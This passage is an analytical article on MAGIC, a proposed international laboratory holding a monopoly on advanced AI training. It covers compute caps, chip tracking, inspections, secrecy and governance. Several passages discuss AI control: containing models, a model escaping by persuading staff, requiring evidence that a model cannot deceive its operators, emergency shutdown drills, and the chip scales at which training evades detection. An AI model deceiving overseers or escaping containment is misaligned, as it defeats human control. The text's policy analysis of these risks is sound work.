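# MAGIC: the proposal to confine advanced AI development to one international laboratory

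## What MAGIC proposes and how it differs from other plans for a "CERN for AI"

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is a proposed international laboratory that would have a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced artificial intelligence. States would create it by treaty, support it jointly and share what it produced. They would also forbid everyone else on their territory, including companies, to train AI systems above a certain size. The proposal dates from 2023, when heads of government, the UN secretary-general and the chief executives of AI companies were all calling for some kind of international body for AI. MAGIC goes much further than the inspectorate many of them had in mind.

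Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) set out the plan in a paper of a few pages, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. When it appeared in October, Jason Hausenloy was at a school in Singapore, Andrea Miotti at Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Claire Dennis at Princeton University. They present MAGIC as one possible scenario and leave room for other bodies alongside it, such as a scientific observatory. They suggest one way the world might get there, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI work first stop that work at home, and a treaty grows out of those national bans. They say they do not address whether MAGIC is politically feasible or what laws would enforce the ban. The objection that it will never happen may still be right, but they deliberately left that question out.

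AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work, though people dispute that definition, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the term has no agreed meaning. Some use it interchangeably with superintelligence, which more usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Because these terms are too loose to define a ban, the plan uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). Only MAGIC may train models above a compute cap called the "Horizon Threshold", which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. This ban on everyone else is the moratorium. Others may still train models between a lower "Frontier Threshold" and the cap, but they must report the run and submit to audits.

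### The argument for a single laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because AI systems can gain abilities quickly during training, and nobody understands the internal computations of today's models well enough to predict which abilities will emerge. They think testing a finished model, as several proposals of the time recommended, comes too late because a dangerous model would already exist. States regulate biological weapons without waiting for somebody to engineer one, and they see no reason to treat AI differently. They want control to start before training begins and continue throughout, with someone able to abort the run at the first sign of a dangerous capability. Because they believe this oversight must be central, tight and constant, they conclude that one closely watched facility should do all advanced AI development and everyone else should stop.

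The early steps of the argument are reasonable, but one piece of the evidence also counts against MAGIC. The proposal notes that some capabilities of large models were discovered only after release to millions of people. If so, someone observing the training run would have missed them too, and observers at MAGIC would miss such capabilities as well. Closer observation wouldn't solve this problem, but the laboratory's research programme might, because it aims to develop new kinds of system whose limits people can know in advance.

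The last step has a bigger gap, because the need for central, tight and constant oversight doesn't require a monopoly. Five companies could keep their laboratories while an international agency put inspectors in each, with access to every large training run and the power to halt it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses inspections of large data centres, modelled partly on nuclear safeguards, and raises the possibility of automated monitoring that could examine a training run closely without exposing its secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues come close to such an arrangement themselves when they allow that MAGIC might be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, with some loss of security and control.

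The same paper gives better reasons for a monopoly. Safer designs will probably be slower to build or less capable (the paper borrows the term "safety tax" for this), so where several developers compete, the unsafe system tends to win. Inspectors could hold five companies to a minimum standard, but each company would have a strong incentive to do no more than that, and nobody yet knows how to write a standard that reliably separates a safe training run from a dangerous one. If large runs are banned outside the laboratory, inspectors there only need to establish whether one is taking place, not whether it is safe. A monopoly also leaves fewer places to steal a model from, since anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model.

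Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups and approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. A monopoly would also have no rival laboratories that might notice its mistakes.

MAGIC would also still require inspection. Member states would have to verify that the others were enforcing the moratorium, which the paper compares to the work of an "IAEA for AI". Such an international body would inspect and verify AI development, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material, without developing AI itself. Ho and colleagues warn that states are less likely to agree to more intrusive monitoring, and they cite the failed negotiations over verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. MAGIC needs such an agreement at least as much as a system of five inspected companies would, and it also requires building the laboratory. Whether the laboratory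 is worth adding seems to depend mostly on how much one fears competition between supervised companies and doubts that anyone would recognise a dangerous run in time.

### Four features, and what stays legal

Hausenloy and colleagues give the laboratory four features. It would be exclusive, meaning nobody else could lawfully train a model above the compute cap, and member states would require cloud-computing companies to block any attempt. It would be safety-focused, starting with models no more capable than existing ones, moving on only after proving them safe, and stopping if it couldn't. It would be among the most secure sites on Earth, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet. It would also be collective, so any country could join and share in the benefits, though far fewer people would have access to the most advanced research.

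Most current AI work would stay legal. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, could continue unchanged, as could general-purpose models below the oversight threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that people can misuse these general-purpose models, but regard them as largely controllable because they act under human supervision. This judgment concerns the small models of 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues expect better algorithms to make small models more capable, so they propose lowering the threshold over time, which would shrink the range of legal models as the field advanced.

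### Where the idea came from

The closest forerunner is "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an April 2023 Financial Times essay by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom the British government put in charge of its new taskforce on AI models within months. Hogarth imagined an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, where experts would do all the work on what he called God-like AI. Governments would make such work illegal everywhere else, and companies could sell the results only once researchers had shown them to be safe. MAGIC shares these features and adds a treaty, a membership and a number for the cap.

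In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, suggested an international body for AI. *AI relevant regulation CERN*, a forum post from the effective altruism community, lists CERN and the IAEA as the two models under discussion at the time.

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues, a group of eleven from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four possible international bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does on climate. (A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.) An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and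 spread access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse.

MAGIC in effect combines the last three into one institution and adds a monopoly, which none of the four has. Ho and colleagues worry that the AI Safety Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies with frontier models, and that those companies would refuse to hand over their models for study. Neither problem arises under MAGIC, because no frontier companies would remain. But MAGIC also takes on the other bodies' problems, above all persuading states to accept intrusive monitoring and keeping dangerous technology from spreading among the members who share it.

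### What CERN is

Ho and colleagues modelled the AI Safety Project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, European governments founded CERN in 1954 to pool expertise and money for fundamental research on a scale no single country could afford. Its member states pay for it from public funds, under a treaty that requires it to make its results generally available and avoid military work. The treaty does not stop anyone else from building a particle accelerator, and the United States, Japan and Germany have all built their own.

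Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for keeping control of a technology by concentrating it in one place. That is fair for the Large Hadron Collider, but the collider has no rival because it cost so much, whereas MAGIC would have none because rivals would be illegal. MAGIC's science would also be largely secret, unlike CERN's. Both involve a treaty, pooled support and a big shared site, though the site is a weaker parallel than it looks. Rüland, in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, reports an objection from European AI researchers that computing power, unlike a collider, does not have to be in one place; MAGIC would put it in one place for security reasons.

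An American plan from 1946 resembles MAGIC more closely. The United States proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would have owned and run the dangerous parts of nuclear work, while individual nations stayed out of them. The Soviet Union and the United States could not agree on the plan, and the Authority was never created. Ho and colleagues list the Authority among the possible models for their Collaborative.

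### Plans that share the name

People use "CERN for AI" to describe very different kinds of publicly funded joint AI research. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label, according to a comment drafted with an AI model under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Wright complained in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that some of the proposals are vague and don't make clear whether they aim to make AI safer or more capable. We can distinguish the proposals fairly well by asking whether the joint body would build frontier models and whether anyone else would still be allowed to.

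MAGIC would eventually build advanced AI systems, and nobody else would be allowed to. Few other plans combine these two features. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), which would move frontier training runs into one facility and have a separate agency monitor everyone's computing. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import chips in large numbers. Separating the laboratory from the monitoring agency looks like an improvement on MAGIC, since an agency that did both jobs would have to police itself.

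Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, also wants a single project, highly secure and civilian. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and one of Ho's co-authors, would create it by merging the existing frontier efforts. Merging is gentler than prohibition, but it leaves open what happens to a company or country that stays out, which is the case the moratorium is meant to address. Hausenloy and colleagues want to restrict outsiders at once, whereas Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts exclusivity even later than Brundage does. Belfield's plan starts with a pilot project among the United States and its allies, scales up if the pilot works, then brings in the remaining projects, and seeks agreements with adversaries only at the end.

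A much larger group of plans would build frontier models and leave everyone else free to do the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues for a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly the capable countries other than the United States and China, largely on grounds of sovereignty. Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* describes a 2023 petition by LAION, a network of open-source AI researchers, for a public laboratory as an alternative to closed corporate development. LAION wanted the models to be open, the opposite of MAGIC's position on secrecy. *Building CERN for AI*, a costed European blueprint from the Brussels think tank CFG, presents the laboratory as a way to build trustworthy AI.

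The European Commission's plans belong with these, where they involve building models at all. The research network CAIRNE had lobbied since 2018 for a central European hub with satellite clusters, partly to catch up with the United States and China. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took up the phrase, saying in Paris that she had launched the idea of a "CERN of AI". The plans that followed were mostly for hardware, in the form of "gigafactories", which are very large data centres with no research programme of their own. Hogan (2025), in *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step*, reported that some experts welcomed the gigafactory plan but doubted it would be enough. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* was blunter. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the scheme offers 10 billion euros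 of public money for seven sites, which firms bid to build and which must each have at least 100,000 advanced chips.

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland later launched a laboratory with the European Commission, on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They are pooling public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit, with private pledges of 800 million euros over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will work on frontier models from the second quarter of 2027, to reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The laboratory therefore adds a competitor to the race that MAGIC is meant to end.

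A safety-research institute like Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would not build frontier models or stop others from building them. Of these plans, it would therefore require the least from governments and do the least about competition between companies. At the opposite extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the CERN name. It proposes an international halt to dangerous advances, roughly like MAGIC's moratorium, but with no laboratory to continue the work.

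*A CERN for AI is a distraction* uses this range of plans to argue against the idea. It says governments might fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up, but that this would do little for safety. It thinks a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help, but considers this unrealistic, partly because their chief executives would never agree. The post therefore recommends an international treaty with red lines now and an inspection body next. Its author would support the pause and merger if someone made a credible offer, so the disagreement with a plan like MAGIC is about feasibility, which Hausenloy and colleagues set aside. The new European laboratory is consistent with the post's view of what governments might fund, since seven governments have shown that they will pay for a joint laboratory that did not require them to close any others.

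## Banning advanced AI development everywhere else

MAGIC would have a monopoly only if its member states could stop everyone else from training large models. Hausenloy and colleagues want those states to set a compute cap, require cloud companies to refuse any training run above it, monitor one another, track AI chips, and deny the chips to countries that don't join. They give each step only a few sentences, so much of the detail in this section comes from two treaty drafts that use the same cap.

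### How low the cap is

The cap of 10^24 FLOP was already below the compute used to train the best model of its time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 seven months before the proposal appeared, and training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, over ten times the cap. That figure comes from the *Summary* of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year. If that rate held for three years after GPT-4, the largest training runs of early 2026 used more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP, over 600 times the cap.

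A moratorium at 10^24 would therefore take legal development back several years. Scher and colleagues still chose that number in November 2025, because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous and they think setting the limit too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made navies scrap existing ships.

Models are harder to scrap, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of them had exceeded the cap and developers had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, but would forbid anyone to train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues have no such rule and would now need one, since a developer could otherwise add almost 10^24 FLOP of training to a published model without breaking the cap. *An international treaty to implement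 a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is stricter and would ban developing, possessing or using any model above the cap, which would have meant withdrawing GPT-4.

Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 1,000 of them would reach the cap in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model, but far more could now afford a training run at the cap.

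The oversight threshold, above which developers must report a run, covers much smaller projects. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify it. Miotti sets it at 10^21 FLOP, which 16 such chips would reach in two days. Scher and colleagues set it at 10^22 FLOP, which would take the same chips 18 days.

### Who would refuse a large run

Hausenloy and colleagues say that cloud companies could block large training runs without any new domestic monitoring, because almost all AI developers work with a cloud company and these companies already track the size of training runs for billing and to enforce their terms of service.

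The idea that cloud providers could enforce the ban was doubtful in 2023 and is less plausible now. Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, and xAI built its own in Memphis, so no outside company can refuse them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and also develop models, so they would have to police themselves. An independent provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum FLOP those chips could have performed. But it may not know whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one, or had rented more chips elsewhere for the same job.

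*Taking control* (Miotti 2025), written for the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 by a co-author of the MAGIC paper, says a state with a compute cap would need to monitor advanced AI development. Developers would register large projects in a government database, and a small team with a direct line to company executives would watch for danger. Every few months, the team would run a drill to see how fast it could halt a training run or withdraw a model, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. None of this is very expensive, but it is new domestic monitoring, and the claim that a country could do without it seems wrong to me for any country where developers own their chips.

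### Checking on other states

A government that wants to cheat won't report itself, so member states would also have to check one another. Hausenloy and colleagues make this a duty of membership but don't say how it would work. Under Miotti's treaty, states would first declare their own large concentrations of hardware, and later talks would set the rules for independent inspectors.

Scher and colleagues propose much more specific rules. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would monitor these facilities continuously. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections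 than running a finished model does. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. Scher and colleagues would use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers, national intelligence services and short-notice inspections. They think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are easy to find, and that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

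On these estimates, a ban would work well against frontier training runs but much less well against runs near the cap. A run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about six months, and it would be detected. A run at the cap needs only 1,000 chips for a month, and detection at that scale is doubtful. A violator willing to wait five months could use just 200 chips.

Hausenloy and colleagues also want a "chip directory", since in 2023 almost any company could buy AI chips and nobody tracked them afterwards. Tracking is made more practical by the small number of companies that produce the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Monitors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared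 facility.

Export controls depend on the same bottlenecks. Member states would refuse to sell AI chips, their designs or the equipment to make them to any country that stayed out or broke the rules. That could hold back most countries for years. It would affect China least, because China has its own chip industry, so export controls are no substitute for Chinese membership. Hausenloy and colleagues don't mention force, but Scher and colleagues would also allow, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

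### A cap that has to keep falling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP would take 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, which is about 107 chips running for ten days.

Small changes in the rate of progress make little difference. If the compute needed halved every eight months, 128 chips would be required. But if it fell tenfold a year, the same capability would take only 10^21 FLOP after three years, or two days on 16 chips. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

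The threefold rate may be too pessimistic for this purpose, because it describes years in which companies competed freely and could test new methods in very large training runs. A moratorium would end both, so I expect a ban would slow progress but not stop it.

Hausenloy and colleagues would keep lowering the compute cap, but they admit that it may eventually become unworkable as advanced models get smaller and cheaper. Lowering the cap keeps dangerous models covered as they need less compute, but about 100 chips would then be enough to violate it, and Scher and colleagues expect detection to become difficult at that scale.

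It would also restrict ordinary research. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, which include somewhat more efficient training than the example above, such a cluster would reach 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 27 days. So three years into the moratorium, a month of training on a university cluster could be illegal. A compute cap also applies equally to a general-purpose model and a medical one of the same size. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow systems could continue unchanged, but a falling cap would eventually restrict them too unless the treaty made exceptions, as the MIRI draft does for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

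Scher and colleagues conclude that the treaty must also restrict research, though they call doing so "normally a bad idea". Their draft covers work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant research, few enough for governments to check through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also verify that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list.

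It's hard to see how MAGIC could last many years without a similar rule. The laboratory would add to the problem, because its scientists would look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders could use such methods to make the largest existing models far more capable, and therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states.

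### From national bans to a treaty

*Taking control* set out a timeline for moving from national bans to a treaty and then to MAGIC. One major country would adopt a cap, and a second summit, six months after the British one, would consider a treaty. Most of the major AI powers would have signed it within a year, by November 2024, but no such treaty exists.

The plan would be hardest on the first country to adopt it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. An American ban would therefore need to lead to an international agreement very quickly, or the government would be under great pressure to drop it.

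The American plan of 1946 for an Atomic Development Authority failed partly over whether American disarmament or international control should come first. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, proposed that the United States give up its atomic bombs only once international control was working, and that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and objected to losing its veto and to the powers of the inspectors. The talks deadlocked, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

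Hausenloy and colleagues reverse Baruch's order by having the leading country stop before any other country has promised anything. That removes one of the Soviet objections, but it requires the United States to take the risk it refused in 1946. Scher and colleagues address the other main objection by keeping the veto. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council, which could act only if both agreed. China could sign this more easily than the Soviet Union could sign Baruch's plan. But the council also approves short-notice inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

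### A laboratory or an inspectorate

Arms control usually frees money for other uses. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that AI is different because the models with military uses will also cure diseases and create wealth. A country that gave up these models would lose those benefits, so Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a nonstarter. They propose that the United States and China share the technology instead. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and if both countries always have the best one, neither can use it to dominate the other.

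A promise to share wouldn't be credible, since either country could secretly develop a better model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want a joint laboratory that is the best in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would adapt each model into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would each get about half of the computing power for running them.

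Goldstein and Salib's plan is the best reply I know of to the charge that no great power would agree to MAGIC, because both governments would gain something from it. But it only partly helps MAGIC. Their laboratory would stay ahead by outspending everyone, without banning others' work, and would advance capabilities as fast as it responsibly could. MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones and might stop there for years, while its members gave up much of what Goldstein and Salib say no country will give up. Their plan has a verification problem too, since each government would still want to know that the other wasn't secretly funding something better.

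The opposite criticism, mentioned earlier, is that a "CERN for AI" distracts from agreeing red lines first and then creating an inspectorate. It assumes that the world lacks research less than it lacks enforcement and political will, which a laboratory does not supply. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals supports this order, since governments agreed limits and then tightened them. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for MAGIC, but it controlled a dangerous product without giving one international laboratory a monopoly on making it.

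I think the criticism is right about the order. The chip register, inspectors and export controls that make the moratorium enforceable would be useful even if no laboratory were built. Without the moratorium, the laboratory would be just another competitor. However, drawing on the Iranian case, Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an international inspectorate would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Inspectors can report a violation, but governments still have to decide what to do about it. MAGIC would have the same weakness because it depends on the same inspections. The laboratory and the inspectorate need not compete, and the Future of Life Institute project described earlier treats them as reinforcing each other.

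### What governments did in 2026

The United States has both resisted and imposed restrictions on advanced AI. President Trump delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced models because he didn't want to threaten the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The order he eventually issued ruled out mandatory licensing. Then on 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those working for American companies, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic cut off every user a day later. The department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

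Lawfare describes the order as the first use of export controls to control access to an AI model. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States now in effect has a licensing system for the most powerful models. The episode is evidence that governments can and will stop a leading AI company, since this one did so in a day using existing law. It is weaker evidence for a moratorium, because the order restricted who could use two finished models and left Anthropic free to train the next one. The order also treated the models as something to keep from foreigners, which is a poor precedent for a project that would share them.

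Relations with China improved a little in the autumn. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" when they met in Washington in September, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese statement simply says "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as promising to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned about losing control of AI.

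Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue. The US and Chinese governments' September announcement does not limit anyone's AI training. But it resembles the early part of the path Scher and colleagues sketch towards their proposed treaty, in which the two countries set up secure channels between senior officials. The countries would also tell each other where their data centres are and give notice of large training runs before negotiating a ban.

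## Running the single laboratory

If the ban held, MAGIC could work slowly, because nobody else could lawfully get ahead of it. Its research plan depends heavily on that freedom.

### What it would build, and when it would stop

Hausenloy and colleagues would have the laboratory start with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Its scientists would look for designs that people can interpret and whose limits they can know beforehand, rather than simply scale up those models. They would try to build a "provably safe" model that matches existing ones, and would slowly make their models more capable only after they succeeded. If they couldn't prove a model safe, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

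The paper names two candidates for a safer design. "Cognitive emulation", an approach associated with Conjecture, Miotti's employer at the time, tries to make a system predictable by having it imitate human reasoning. The "open agency" model separates the part of a system that represents the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little empirical evidence for safer designs. They argue that one must be possible because people are human-level systems and no individual has wiped out humanity. This argument is weak because a person, unlike an AI system, can't be copied a million times.

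A laboratory that began with the largest current models would now have a dangerous model on its first day. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The laboratory could begin with GPT-4 instead, but a proof at that level might not carry over to the models people now use.

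MAGIC would first build narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as extensions of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and release results after checking them for danger. General-purpose systems would follow if MAGIC judged them safe enough. Members would benefit early, and sharing the results with one more country would cost almost nothing. But narrow work would stay legal outside MAGIC, and AlphaFold shows that companies can do it. MAGIC would be essential only for narrow systems that need more compute than the cap allows.

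### What would count as proof

Hausenloy and colleagues don't define "provably safe" or say who would decide. Miotti goes further in *Taking control*, where MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would need "compelling affirmative evidence" before going ahead. The paper gives examples of such evidence for companies training smaller models, which might show that they understand how their model reaches conclusions, that they know every fact the model has learned, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting round its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti calls these illustrations and says that experts do not know how to show that an AI system is safe.

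He would like a numerical risk limit like those used in nuclear power. The American regulator's goal is for a plant to raise nearby residents' cancer risk by no more than 0.1%. Engineers can estimate such a figure because they have records of how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems that deceive their operators.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework for frontier AI because its main requirements rely on things that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and certified assessors.

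The most literal reading of "provably safe" is a mathematical guarantee. ARIA is seeking such guarantees through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme, and says very little research has gone into the problem. Even a successful proof would only show that a system stays within a written specification. Engineers can write down most of what must not happen when software runs a power grid, but nobody knows how to express "does no harm" mathematically for a general-purpose system that talks to people.

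On present knowledge, MAGIC's stopping rule would probably work as intended and halt development before the laboratory built anything more capable than today's models. But a laboratory with thousands of staff and an expensive data centre would be under pressure to accept ambiguous evidence as proof, so its own researchers shouldn't be the judges. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development. CFG proposes an independent expert board on scaling and deployment, which would advise a governing board of national representatives. MAGIC needs a similar body, preferably with the power to stop work.

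The laboratory also needs a rule for research done by AI systems, which Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a board set red lines on how much authority those systems get, with oversight increasing as they speed up the work. Without such limits, the laboratory could develop several generations of models before outside evaluators finished examining one.

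### Security and the emergency switch

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's sensitive systems to run on specialised, encrypted hardware with no internet connection. Guards, cameras and biometric locks would protect the site. Scientists would work in separate compartments and submit to strict background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", which the paper compares to nuclear facilities' checks on finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses forbidding similar work after they left. The site would be in a neutral country, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore for its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

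The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a project this large can keep a secret. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from the public but not from the Soviet Union, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on the design. MAGIC would face the same kind of adversary, and its own policy would require it to hire from rival countries. The proposed non-compete clauses would do little to prevent leaks, because competing work would already be illegal in member states and a country outside the treaty would have no reason to enforce the clauses.

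The laboratory would also have to contain its own models. David Wood (2024), on the blog *dw2*, points out that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that some AI systems may find psychological as well as physical ways to escape. Disconnecting the laboratory from the internet would not prevent an escape if a model could persuade a member of staff to take something out of the building.

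*Taking control* adds an emergency system that MAGIC would maintain for world leaders. Regulators would watch for danger through data-centre monitoring, audits and protected whistleblowers. If the risk passed an agreed level, they would alert MAGIC and the governments concerned, and officials would halt the training run or withdraw the model. They would rehearse this in the regular drills described earlier.

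The system can stop a training run, or a model that a company serves from its own computers, but it can't recall model weights that somebody has already copied. It also seems designed mainly for companies outside MAGIC. Within MAGIC, a director would have to shut down the laboratory's own work, and might hesitate. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes instead giving every participating country substantial means to monitor and halt dangerous development. One nervous or hostile government could then stop work needlessly, but that matters less for a laboratory that is supposed to go slowly.

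### Objections to one secret laboratory

Safer designs may be weaker, which is the "safety tax" mentioned earlier. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that none of the designs they name could compete with a conventional model given more compute. They reply that the moratorium would leave the safer model without a legal rival.

An illegal rival would still have an advantage, which would grow as training got cheaper. A government tempted to cheat would keep comparing MAGIC's cautious models with what it could build itself, so the more MAGIC sacrificed for safety, the better enforcement would have to be.

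Secrecy also excludes people who might notice mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues offer a partial remedy in a footnote. Outside researchers would continue to work on fundamental problems, such as interpreting models' internal computations and proving limits on their behaviour. In some versions of the plan, these researchers could use a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that they would access remotely under MAGIC's monitoring.

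Another remedy is to run several approaches within the laboratory. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues suggest three to ten research programmes in *CERN for AI*, the 2024 report behind CFG's blueprint. They argue that companies mostly copy one another's strategies, so competition produces less variety than expected. This answers the worry about rival ideas well, but it answers the worry about criticism less well, since the same institution would fund every programme.

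CFG would make secrecy the exception, and could end a programme that hid information without a clear security reason. MAGIC can't be that open, because outsiders might use its methods to strengthen unsafe models. It may therefore be unable to publish the findings that most need outside checking, and would have to rely on a small group of reviewers with security clearance.

A single site is also a single target for spies, saboteurs or missiles. Hausenloy and colleagues allow a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a fallback. Such a network could survive the loss of one site, and its laboratories could check each other's proofs. But a network of nine would let a thief choose the worst-guarded site, and security staff would have to vet nine workforces. The laboratories would also have to either share their models, which would put a copy worth stealing at each site, or duplicate much of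 the work. Two or three laboratories would probably provide most of the benefit of this checking at far less risk than nine.

Hausenloy and colleagues also say that researchers can work remotely instead of moving to the site. That is hard to reconcile with cutting the systems off from the internet, since anyone working on the most sensitive models would have to be in the building.

### Staff, chips and money

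Hausenloy and colleagues give no budget. The best guide to scale is Juijn and colleagues' estimate of €31.5 billion over three years for a European laboratory:

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips | €13 billion |
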